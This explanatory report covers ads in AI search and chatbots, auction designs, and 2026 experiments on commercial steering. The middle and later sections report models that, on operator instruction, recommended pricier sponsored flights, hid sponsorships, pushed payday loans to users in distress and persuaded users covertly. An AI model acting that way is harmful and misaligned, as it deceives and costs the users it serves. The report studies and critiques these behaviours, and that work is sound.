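When Google began selling search ads in 2000, it ran them in separate, labeled spaces, and buying an ad did not move a site up the ordinary results. In 2002, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) urged search companies to label paid results clearly. A label lets readers discount an ad and compare it with the unpaid results, but it does not prevent or reveal a small hidden adjustment to those unpaid results.

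### Where ads appear now

Google shows ads above and below AI Overviews in more than 200 markets. It also shows them inside Overviews, in English, in 12 countries, but not on sensitive subjects such as healthcare, finance, gambling and politics. Advertisers can't choose to appear inside an Overview, opt out or get separate figures on how their ads performed there.

Google has shown ads in AI Mode in the United States since it began testing them in 2025. On 28 October 2026, it announced that it was extending them to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. It also introduced ads after follow-up questions in the United States, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026).

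*Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test of the new format by the search journalist Barry Schwartz. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode compared five phones and asked whether he used an iPhone or an Android, and Google showed four phone ads underneath. He replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether the $1,999 iPhone Duo needed a case. AI Mode "highly recommended" one, and Google showed another set of ads, which included a case. This is sensible advice for an expensive folding phone, but it is also the answer that most benefits case sellers. The conversation alone doesn't show whether the ads influenced the recommendation.

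Google has also begun testing ads that are harder to separate from the answer. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes "Highlighted Answers", paid entries in the lists of recommendations that AI Mode writes. Someone asking for the best language apps could see an advertiser's app in the list, labelled "Sponsored". Gemini also writes an explanation of the product as part of the ad. Google calls this explanation independent, although the advertiser pays for the ad.

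According to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" in October 2024 and said they somewhat misaligned users' incentives with those of the company serving them. OpenAI announced ads in January 2026, a reversal that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) links to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year.

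The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company labels the ads, puts them below the answer and keeps them away from health and politics. By August, OpenAI had launched them in countries including Britain, Japan and Brazil.

Other companies have made different choices. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Perplexity began running sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but later stopped running ads. Anthropic has refused to run ads. The table below shows Qiu and Mei's comparison of the companies' public commitments as of May 2026, updated with Google's later changes.

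| Product | Where ads appear | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Above, below and inside the answer | Labels, and no ads inside answers on sensitive subjects |
| AI Mode | Below answers, including follow-ups; paid list entries in testing | "Sponsored" labels |
| ChatGPT | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers, and advertisers do not see chats |
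| Copilot | Below the answer | Ads stay separate from the answer |
| Perplexity | Nowhere, though users can buy products through it | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | Nowhere | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unrequested product placement |

Google does not publish how often ads appear in AI Mode. According to outside estimates, they appear on about 29% of commercial prompts there and about 26% in ChatGPT. The share of all prompts with ads must be lower, since few advertisers would bid on prompts with no commercial purpose, such as a question about the Thirty Years' War.

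### How the auction works

When several advertisers want the same space, the company holds an auction. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, described a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". By late November, OpenAI had removed that wording from the guide, which also described automatic bidding. OpenAI's separate guide for users still explained that relevance and bids both affect which ad comes first.

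Suppose advertiser A bids $4 for a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.5, while B bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The auction multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance.

*A: $4 × 0.5 = 2.0*

*B: $3 × 0.8 = 2.4*

B wins despite bidding less. It pays the lowest bid that would have matched A's score, which is 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 a click.

Because the price depends on A's score, B gains nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to it. If a click is worth $3 and B bids $2.40, B's score falls to 1.92 and it loses a click it could have bought at a profit. If B bids more than $3, it could win the auction but have to pay more than the click is worth.

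Weighting by relevance gives users some protection, because an advertiser with an irrelevant ad has to bid much more to win. But a relevant ad can still be for a bad product, such as a fragile phone case shown to someone asking about phone cases.

Relevance can also depend on the AI answer, since Google matches ads inside Overviews partly to the Overview's text. Suppose a different wording of the answer raised A's relevance from 0.5 to 0.7. A's score would rise to 2.8, so A would win and pay 2.4 / 0.7 = $3.43 a click. If relevance measures how likely people are to click, the search company's expected income from the space is proportional to price times relevance. That would rise from $2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0 to $3.43 × 0.7 = 2.4, so the company would earn 20% more even though neither advertiser changed its bid.

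### Proposals to sell influence over the text

Economists and computer scientists have proposed auctions in which advertisers pay to change the answer itself. In one design, each advertiser has its own language model, and the auction blends the models' predictions of the next word in proportion to the bids. If one hotel's model gives its own name a 90% chance of coming next, and a rival's model gives that name 10%, a bid twice the rival's produces a blended chance of

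*(2 × 90% + 1 × 10%) / 3 = 63%*

The reader would see a fluent sentence that mentions a hotel, with no sign that anyone had paid for the mention. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product that openly auctions placements inside generated text.

Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose a rule to stop such auctions from ruining the answer. The system writes each part of the answer from one source, which can be either an ordinary page or an ad. An ad may compete only if the advertiser's bid is at least

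*minimum bid = value of the ordinary content / relevance of the ad*

If the ordinary content is worth 1.2, an ad with a relevance of 0.4 must bid at least $3, and one with a relevance of 0.1 must bid at least $12. These minimum bids exclude ads that would lower the answer's total value. In Han and Dai's experiments, the resulting answers stayed closer to the ad-free version than those from an earlier auction.

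But "total value" includes the answer's value to advertisers. An almost irrelevant ad still qualifies if the advertiser bids $15, because the advertiser's gain can outweigh the reader's loss.

After excluding the weakest ads, the auction adds a penalty for departing from a reference mix of sources. Suppose one ad qualifies, with a relevance of 0.4, and the ordinary page has a relevance of 0.6. In the reference mix, the ad supplies the text 40% of the time. With a $5 bid and a weak penalty, its share rises to about 60%, while a penalty ten times as strong holds it to about 42%. No penalty can push the share below 40%, because the reference mix already includes the ad. A "quality-preserving" auction can therefore still give the reader a different answer from the one they would have got without advertising.

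Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose separating ads from the answer more cleanly. The model first writes an answer without ads, and the system then inserts labelled, pre-written ads between the sentences, leaving the answer's wording unchanged. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's question. The system estimates how well each category fits each gap in the text. If a hotel chain bids $2 and a gap has a 70% chance of being about hotels, the gap is worth an estimated $1.40 to the chain.

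This design also fits the FTC's policy that advertising is deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. Users may still dislike it. When Xu, Chen and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, 65% rated ads in AI responses unacceptable and 4% rated them acceptable. The sample was small, and few people had seen such ads by then.

### The argument that advertising will bend answers

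Even if no advertiser can buy a word of the answer, advertising could still change it in the way Brin and Page feared. The argument has four premises:

1. Revenue guides the company's decisions about its product.
2. Those decisions shape how the company trains and instructs the model.
3. Users cannot see the resulting change in the answers.
4. Because nobody sees the change, nobody corrects it.

Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Alphabet's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, according to Abu-Fadel's *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (2026). Southern's *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (2026) lists AI Mode's lower earnings among the reasons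 given for the slowdown. On the day it reported these results, Google announced that it was expanding AI Mode ads.

But Google promoted AI Mode for more than a year while AI Mode earned less than ordinary search. If Google cared only about the next quarter's ad revenue, it would have kept people on the old results page. It presumably feared losing users to ChatGPT, so its revenue motive also includes keeping them satisfied enough to return.

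No public evidence shows that ad revenue has influenced how any search company trains its model, so the second premise is the weakest. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT can't see them unless a user shares one with it. This prevents the most direct way an ad could influence an answer, but OpenAI could still choose versions of the model that give more commercial answers.

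Suppose a company compares two versions of its model. Users rate them about equally, but one names products slightly more often and brings in 2% more ad revenue, so the company picks that one. After ten such choices in a row, ad revenue is 22% higher, although nobody has told the model to favour advertisers. If each choice also lowers user satisfaction by 0.3 points, which is too little for the test to detect, satisfaction falls by 3 points in total.

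A company can prevent this by keeping revenue out of the comparison. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, not for time spent. Search Engine Land reports that Asad Awan of OpenAI described a ranking that puts user trust first, ahead of user value, advertiser value and revenue. That is the right order, but it offers little protection in the example above, because the test detects no loss of trust or user value and revenue then decides the outcome.

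Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of change. People can see a labelled ad, and they may notice if ChatGPT suddenly recommends one mattress to everybody. They are unlikely to notice if answers about back pain mention mattresses 12% of the time instead of 10%, because each user sees only one version of the answer and answers vary from run to run. Experiments have also found that people often miss ads written into a chatbot's text.

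The fourth premise is too strong as it stands, because several things could correct the answers even if users can't see the problem.

Fear of damaging its reputation probably keeps a company from deliberately biasing answers to sell products. If a leaked document showed that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to sell mattresses, the company would lose trust that took years to build, and employees know this. This fear works less well against gradual drift, which involves no incriminating instruction that could leak. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures would also stay flat if the answers had changed without anyone noticing.

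Competition could help if users could compare quality. They can ask Claude the same question they asked ChatGPT, and Anthropic has an interest in publicising any bias in its rivals' answers. But when Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he cited an internal Google study from 2020 which found that the company would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. Chatbots have made the market more competitive since the study, so its finding may no longer hold.

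Subscriptions could help too, since dissatisfied subscribers can cancel. If free and paying users share a model, users who see ads also benefit from the standards that subscribers demand. This protection is stronger for ChatGPT, which has a large subscription business, than for AI Overviews, where most users pay nothing. It also depends on subscribers noticing a problem that other users miss.

OpenAI promises answer independence, stating that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses. This gives outsiders a specific claim to test, and breaking the promise could expose the company to legal action for deceiving consumers. Google's guide to ads in AI Overviews contains no equivalent promise. OpenAI's wording about advertisers doesn't rule out the company gradually changing the answers itself, without any advertiser asking it to.

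I think the argument shows that advertising puts lasting pressure on answers, and that the usual corrections work least well against small changes. It doesn't show that answers have already changed.

### What an outside audit could verify

Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by buying ads. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* announced tools that let businesses buy ads themselves. Researchers could recruit 40 small brands, choose 20 at random to advertise, and ask ChatGPT for product recommendations before and during the campaign. If payments affected answers, ChatGPT would start mentioning the 20 advertised brands more often than the others. Random selection matters because brands that choose to advertise may also be growing for other reasons.

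To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mentions from 20% to 22%, the test would need about 6,500 independent answers in each group. Automated queries make that feasible, but detecting a bias half as large would take roughly four times as many answers.

Comparing ChatGPT's free and paid plans would be easier but less informative. It could show whether the company gives the model different instructions when ads are present. But if training had already made the shared model more commercial, both plans would have the same bias and the comparison would not reveal it.

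Auditors could look for that kind of drift by asking the same questions every month about problems that people can solve without buying anything. They would record how often each product recommends a purchase instead of something the user already owns, such as a plunger for a blocked drain. If the rate rose in products with ads but not in Claude, that would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that ads were the cause, since companies change their models for many reasons.

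Proof requires the comparison that Qiu and Mei use to define commercial influence:

*influence = chance of recommending the product with the commercial intervention − chance without it*

If a model recommends a kettle in 30% of answers with the intervention and 24% without it, the influence is 6 percentage points. The company can measure the influence of an instruction in the system prompt by deleting it and running the model again. To measure the influence of drift in training, it would need a version of the model trained without the commercial pressure, which may not exist.

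An auditor with inside access could instead check the company's decisions by reading the system prompts, examining what the training rewards, and looking at the figures managers used to choose between versions. If ad revenue appeared nowhere in those records, the second premise would be much less plausible for that company. No search company has published an audit like this.

### Commissions, self-preferencing and publishers

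A search company can have a financial interest in its answers even if it sells no ads. If it takes a commission on purchases, it earns more when users buy more expensive things. With a hypothetical 2% commission, it would earn $32 on a $1,600 phone and $12 on a $600 phone.

OpenAI announced a fee of this kind in September 2025, when it let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT. It promised that products with its Instant Checkout feature would get no preference in the results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was better for the user, and it may be, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient, but OpenAI also earned the fee when users bought that way.

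Self-preferencing involves no outside payment, so a promise about advertisers doesn't cover it. Google owns YouTube, one of the four sites that AI Overviews cited most in the spring 2026 sample. YouTube has so much material that it would probably be near the top even without favouritism. A fair test would compare YouTube with other video sites that have equally relevant videos.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024. In March 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Google Search was still favouring Google's own services, in breach of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large platforms. Those cases concern ranked results and special boxes, where investigators can record which service appears first, but favouritism inside an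 AI-written paragraph would be harder to measure.

Google also gains when an answer keeps people on its own page, where they can see its ads and ask another question. This gives Google a reason to write answers so complete that people don't open the source, even when they would be better off reading it. Publishers lose visits when people stay on Google's page, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed.

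In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. Britain moved faster on the right to refuse. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose rules on the company. One of those rules led Google to begin testing a switch in June 2026 that lets publishers opt out of AI answers.

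The switch may not help publishers much. If one recipe site leaves, Google can write the same answer from other sites, and the one that left loses both the link and the visit. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they left together. Those with the most distinctive reporting have the most to gain from leaving, and if they left, the answers would rely on weaker sources. Publishers' income therefore affects how accurate AI answers can be.

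### How ads can pay for free service

Banning ads would remove one source of pressure on answers, but it would also remove revenue that helps pay for people's use of chat models. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) study this trade-off with an economic model of a single company that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. In the model, ads make the service less useful to the people who see them, but better service makes the ads more valuable.

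An invented example shows the main mechanism. Ten people value a premium plan at $20 and a basic plan at $12. Ten others would pay at most $5 for the basic plan. Adding ads to the basic plan lowers its value to $9 for the first group and slightly over $4 for the second. The ads bring in $4 per basic user. The example ignores the cost of running the service.

| Plans on sale | Premium price | Basic price | Ad revenue | Total revenue |
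|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium only | $20 | – | – | $200 |
| Premium and basic without ads | $13 | $5 | – | $180 |
| Premium and basic with ads | $15 | $4 | $40 | $230 |

Without ads, the company earns more by not serving the second group. If it sold them a $5 basic plan, premium customers could switch to it and come out $7 ahead, so the company would have to cut the premium price to $13 to keep them on premium. Ad revenue makes the basic plan worth offering, so ten people who had no service now get the basic plan.

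Ads can also hurt people who never see them. If the company already sold the basic plan without ads, adding ads would make that plan a worse alternative for premium customers, so the company could raise the premium price from $13 to $15 without improving the premium plan. Ji and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where some people on fully ad-supported plans gain and those on plans with fewer or no ads lose.

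They also find that a moderate limit on ads can be better for users overall than a ban or no limit, because it makes the cheaper plans more useful while keeping some of the ad revenue that pays for them. Cheaper computing can lead the company to offer better service with fewer ads and still earn more from advertising, because each remaining ad is worth more.

These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions. In the model, the company has no competitors, and Ji and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that better answers make ads more valuable. Comparing ads with a world of only paid plans is also a little artificial, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT free, partly with investors' money, for more than three years before it showed an ad. The benefit of ads is therefore better understood as keeping free service going, or improving it, once investors stop covering the cost.

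OpenAI's plans resemble the model's in that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which Google's search business earns in about a day and a half. OpenAI still depends far less on advertising than Google does, so its record so far is a limited guide to how it would behave if ads provided most of its income.

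### What developers' rules say about sponsors

One aim of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, is "avoiding steering users with an agenda". A model that recommended a mattress because the manufacturer was an advertiser would go against that aim.

The rules are looser when another company deploys the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets developers override many of its defaults. OpenAI says that personalisation should never override its more important rules, but it only encourages outside developers to follow this and similar principles. A shop that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model can reasonably tell it to discuss only the shop's own products. The same instruction in a general search engine would mislead people, because they expect a search engine to cover the whole market.

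Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when advising people and should assess Anthropic's products as candidly as anyone else's. This goes further than a promise about advertisers, because it also covers favoritism toward the developer. Companies that deploy Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against the users it is serving.

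Written rules work best against instructions that the model can read. If a system prompt told a model to praise a sponsor's mattress, the model could recognise the conflict with its rules and refuse. But years of product tests could also make a model slightly more likely to recommend buying things. It would then have no instruction to refuse, and might sincerely report that it had no agenda.

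## How advertising can influence what models say and users choose

In 2026, several teams tested what a model does when its operator asks it to favour a sponsor, and how far people follow the model's advice. Outsiders can't yet tell whether years of product tests have made a search company's model more commercial.

### Measuring commercial influence

Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence as the chance that a product is recommended with a commercial intervention minus the chance without it. This measure also covers interventions that never mention the product.

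Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get fit over the winter. Without sponsorship, 20% of its answers suggest a treadmill, and half of those name a particular brand. The chance of naming the brand is

*20% × 50% = 10%*

The brand's maker then pays the operator to have the chatbot favour home exercise equipment. Treadmills now come up in 40% of answers, and the chatbot still names the brand in half of those.

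*40% × 50% = 20%*

The commercial influence is 10 percentage points. An auditor who checked only which treadmills the model prefers would miss this influence, because that preference hasn't changed.

Advice can be unfair even when the figure is low. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) documents that models' recommendations favor established brands, so the baseline can be skewed before anyone pays for advertising. An average can also hide opposite effects on different users. A high figure doesn't prove harm, because the sponsor's product may be just what the user needs.

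### Four levels of influence

Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence. The cases below are hypothetical, and the middle two adapt their examples.

| Level | A case | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a product | A chatbot works a sponsor's hotel into a travel plan | Search answers for the hotel's name, with and without the sponsorship |
| Framing a category | Asked about tiredness, a chatbot dwells on vitamin deficiency and barely mentions sleep, which suits supplement makers | Compare the topics of many answers with and without the intervention |
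| Redirecting an action | An AI travel agent searches Expedia and never tries Booking.com | Log which services the agent calls and test whether payment changes them |
| Shaping lasting preferences | An assistant stores a brand in its memory and keeps favouring it | Follow users for months alongside a comparison group |

Advertising's influence is harder to detect further down the table. An operator can put a label next to a hotel's name, but an answer that dwells on vitamins has no single sentence to label. If the travel agent never searches Booking.com, the user won't know which hotels are missing.

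An assistant can steer a shopper toward a sponsor's product through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of an assistant that asks whether comfort or battery life matters more in a pair of headphones. The two pairs on offer have equally good batteries, but the sponsor's is more comfortable and the rival is better in a way the question leaves out. A shopper who cares most about that other quality can truthfully answer "comfort" and end up with the sponsor's headphones.

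Li tested this by having a model question simulated shoppers and a separate program, which didn't know who the sponsor was, recommend a product. When the questioning model was told to leave the rival's strength out of its questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, compared with 40% after neutral questions. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed nothing. An AI judge found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20 manipulated conversations it checked, so an auditor has to examine the questions as well as the final advice.

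### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. In the system prompt, they told each model that the site earned commission from certain airlines and encouraged it to favour them, but did not require it to. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

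Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, compared with 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline and asked the model to book a flight with it. GPT-5.1 brought up a more expensive sponsored alternative in 94% of trials in one setting and 88% on average.

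The researchers' AI judge found no false statements about either flight, but the models could still mislead users. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the user's own choice about 95% of the time. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, an impartial assistant would do so at most half the time. When models brought up a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight, didn't disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

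The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. They recommended it to 64.1% of users whose job or circumstances suggested a high income, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Wu and colleagues represent the cost to a user as price divided by wealth, so an extra $600 is 0.3% of $200,000 but 12% of $5,000. This gives a model some reason to protect poorer users more, but it doesn't justify advising richer users to pay more for an equivalent flight. Wu and colleagues worry that people may pretend to be poor to get better advice.

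Asking models to reason before answering widened the gap between richer and poorer users. The rate of sponsored recommendations rose by 17.5 percentage points for richer users and fell by 9 points for poorer users, though the fall was within the margin of error.

The most worrying test involved payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt told the model to promote them when "necessary for the user's benefit", and a user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. That condition gave every model a good reason to leave the lenders out. Claude 4.5 Opus left them out in at least 99% of trials, but each of the other models the researchers report on promoted them in at least 60%.

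Some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's sponsored rate for poorer users appears as both 27% and 0%. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than comparisons between particular models.

### The replication on twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer users.

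The open models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A program counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a warning against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated the rate of such errors at below 2%. But 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate close to 10%, even if none contained an error. The true promotion rates are probably still high, but may be lower than those reported.

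Maier and colleagues also found three mistakes in their first attempt that the original paper's description hadn't helped them avoid. Each mistake changed a result by tens of percentage points.

- They limited the AI judge to very short outputs. It used up the limit on its own reasoning and returned no verdict, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.
- Some models returned their answers in a different data field from the one the software read. The software stored blank replies, which lowered the rate at which models seemed to raise sponsored flights.
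- The judge could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the user, so undisclosed sponsorship came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Even after these fixes, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations depended on the judge. GPT-4o labeled 47% of the 1,000 replies as containing one, while two other judges labeled 65% and 71% of the same replies that way.

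One of the replication's main agreements with the original paper is also doubtful. Maier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices and got a baseline value of 0.81, close to the original 0.86. But their 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The original values appear to be probabilities, because Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning has a value of 0, which in log-odds would mean a 50% chance of recommending the sponsored flight. If so, the replication's baseline is 69%, compared with 86% in the original.

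In both studies, the size of the site's commission made little difference. In the replication, raising it from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's sponsored rate by only a few points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model apparently responded to the request to favour sponsors regardless of how much the company stood to earn.

### How far people follow the advice

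A model's recommendation affects a sale only if people act on it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

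Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
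| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among those a person identified as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from search to chat alone made no statistically significant difference (22.4% versus 26.8%). Persuasion raised the chat figure by 34.4 percentage points. Concealed persuasion raised it by about 14 points, and very few people could identify the books it had promoted. Results didn't differ significantly between the five models.

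The chatbots often promoted the sponsored books by making the others sound less appealing. When openly instructed to persuade, they wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and added more caveats about its rivals. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of these caveats. But the researchers didn't vary the caveats themselves, so they may not be why people chose the sponsored books. Some people may have been easier to persuade for other reasons and also prompted more caveats.

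Whether this persuasion harms users is harder to establish. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping sponsored books fell by about 5 percentage points. All the books came from readers' lists of the decade's best, so a sponsored choice was often a good one. People would lose more money if a chatbot persuaded them to book a flight at twice the price, but they might also be harder to persuade.

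### What the experiments show about real products

Most of these results came from models instructed to promote something, and no major search or chatbot company is known to give its model such instructions. So the 83% figure is not an estimate of how often Grok misleads travellers. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) cite the only audit of deployed chatbot ads they know of, which found that ChatGPT kept its ads separate from its answers.

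The tests of flights and lenders also bypassed the products people use. Researchers usually reach models through an API, a connection that lets software send requests directly, but an operator's system prompt and search tools can change a product a great deal. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their APIs, moments apart. On average, the two routes shared only 12.0% of cited domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

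The experiments show that an operator could get many models to push a worse deal by adding a few sentences to the system prompt. Customers might buy more of what the model promoted and rarely notice why. The results don't show whether any search company has done this, how much money people would lose, or whether advertising has changed a model through training.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment also offers some support for keeping ads separate from answers, as most companies do today. When their neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first without arguing for them, users' choices barely changed. This is more like a separate ad than a persuasive answer, although it's only one experiment with cheap books.

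The separation is less complete in newer formats, such as the paid list entries that Google is testing in AI Mode. Ads can also reach AI agents through the outside tools they use. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues contacted 101,363 publicly accessible servers that supply tools to agents and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. Only 9.3% of the ads they examined had an explicit "Sponsored" label, and 42.2% had no disclosure.

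Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the tool's owner a commission and may point to results the tool would have returned anyway. But the agent's model receives the ads as ordinary text. It may drop an ad's label or present an unlabelled ad as its own advice, and the user sees only the model's answer.

### When operators and users want different things

Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. This lets a bank stop customers from talking its chatbot out of its security rules, but it also makes a model more likely to follow an instruction to promote a sponsor's products. Models need to follow security rules like the bank's without following every instruction that costs their users money.

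*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, much as a lawyer does to a client. Under that duty, a conflict of interest is wrong even if it harms nobody. Correcting a few biased answers wouldn't be enough, because the company would still have the conflicting interest and the same control over the model. The argument mainly concerns companies that profit from keeping people engaged, but it extends easily to advertising.

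Whether the duty fits depends on whether a user is more like a lawyer's client, who relies on the lawyer because judging legal advice takes expertise, or a shopper, who knows that the salesperson wants to make a sale. Someone using an airline's own chatbot is close to the shopper, while someone who asks a search engine which phone to buy is closer to the client.

The way a chatbot talks can blur this difference. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. "My pick" sounds like the judgment of an adviser with no stake in the sale. If a sponsor influenced the choice, those words would be misleading even if every fact about the phone was right.

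A reasonable rule would let an operator limit what a model discusses and have it mention sponsors, but not have it mislead or harm the user. Applied to Wu and colleagues' tests, it would work like this:

| Situation | A fair way to serve the operator | Working against the user |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsored flight costs twice as much | Recommend the cheaper one and mention the other with its price and sponsorship | Recommend the sponsored flight |
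| The user has already chosen an airline | Book the flight | Delay the booking to pitch a dearer one |
| The user wants help with a maths problem | Solve it, then perhaps mention a sponsor's study service | Withhold the solution so that the user needs the service |
| A user in financial distress asks for advice | Explain safer options and leave the lender out | Promote a payday loan |

The models did best on the maths problem. They all tried to solve it, though several then advertised a study service that the user no longer needed.

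One way to judge an unclear case is to ask whether users would object if they could read the instruction. Most travellers would probably accept "prefer our partner airlines when the price and times are the same", but few would accept it without the condition.

Operators might object that a model with such rules is worth less to them, and some would switch to a more obedient one, which is easy because models differ so much. A developer that protects users could lose business to one that doesn't, so consumer law has to set a minimum standard for everyone. American law already prohibits deceptive advertising, and Wu and colleagues argue that hiding a sponsorship or a price could violate it.

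An operator that wants its model to put users first can't rely on instructing it to do so, and has to test how its own product behaves. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. In the replication, a similar instruction cut GPT-4o's rate only from 45% to 26%.

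### Labels and ad detectors

Labels are the traditional remedy for hidden advertising. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% range based on the published standard errors runs from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers also ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so factors other than the labels may have affected the difference.

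Even with a 12-point reduction, most of the persuasive effect would remain. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Readers can't tell from a label on one thriller that the chatbot has also disparaged the others.

Ad labels probably work better outside the answer. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared AI answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. They preferred ads nearer the end of the answer when the ads were labelled than when they weren't. The study measured what people liked, not whether they bought wisely, but it suggests that a company can label ads clearly without making its product much less pleasant.

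AI agents need ads to be labeled in a form their software can read. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad and the link's real destination to each paid result. The user's app could then display this information regardless of what the model writes. The proposal depends on tool owners labeling their paid results honestly, although an auditor could catch some who don't by checking their links for commission codes.

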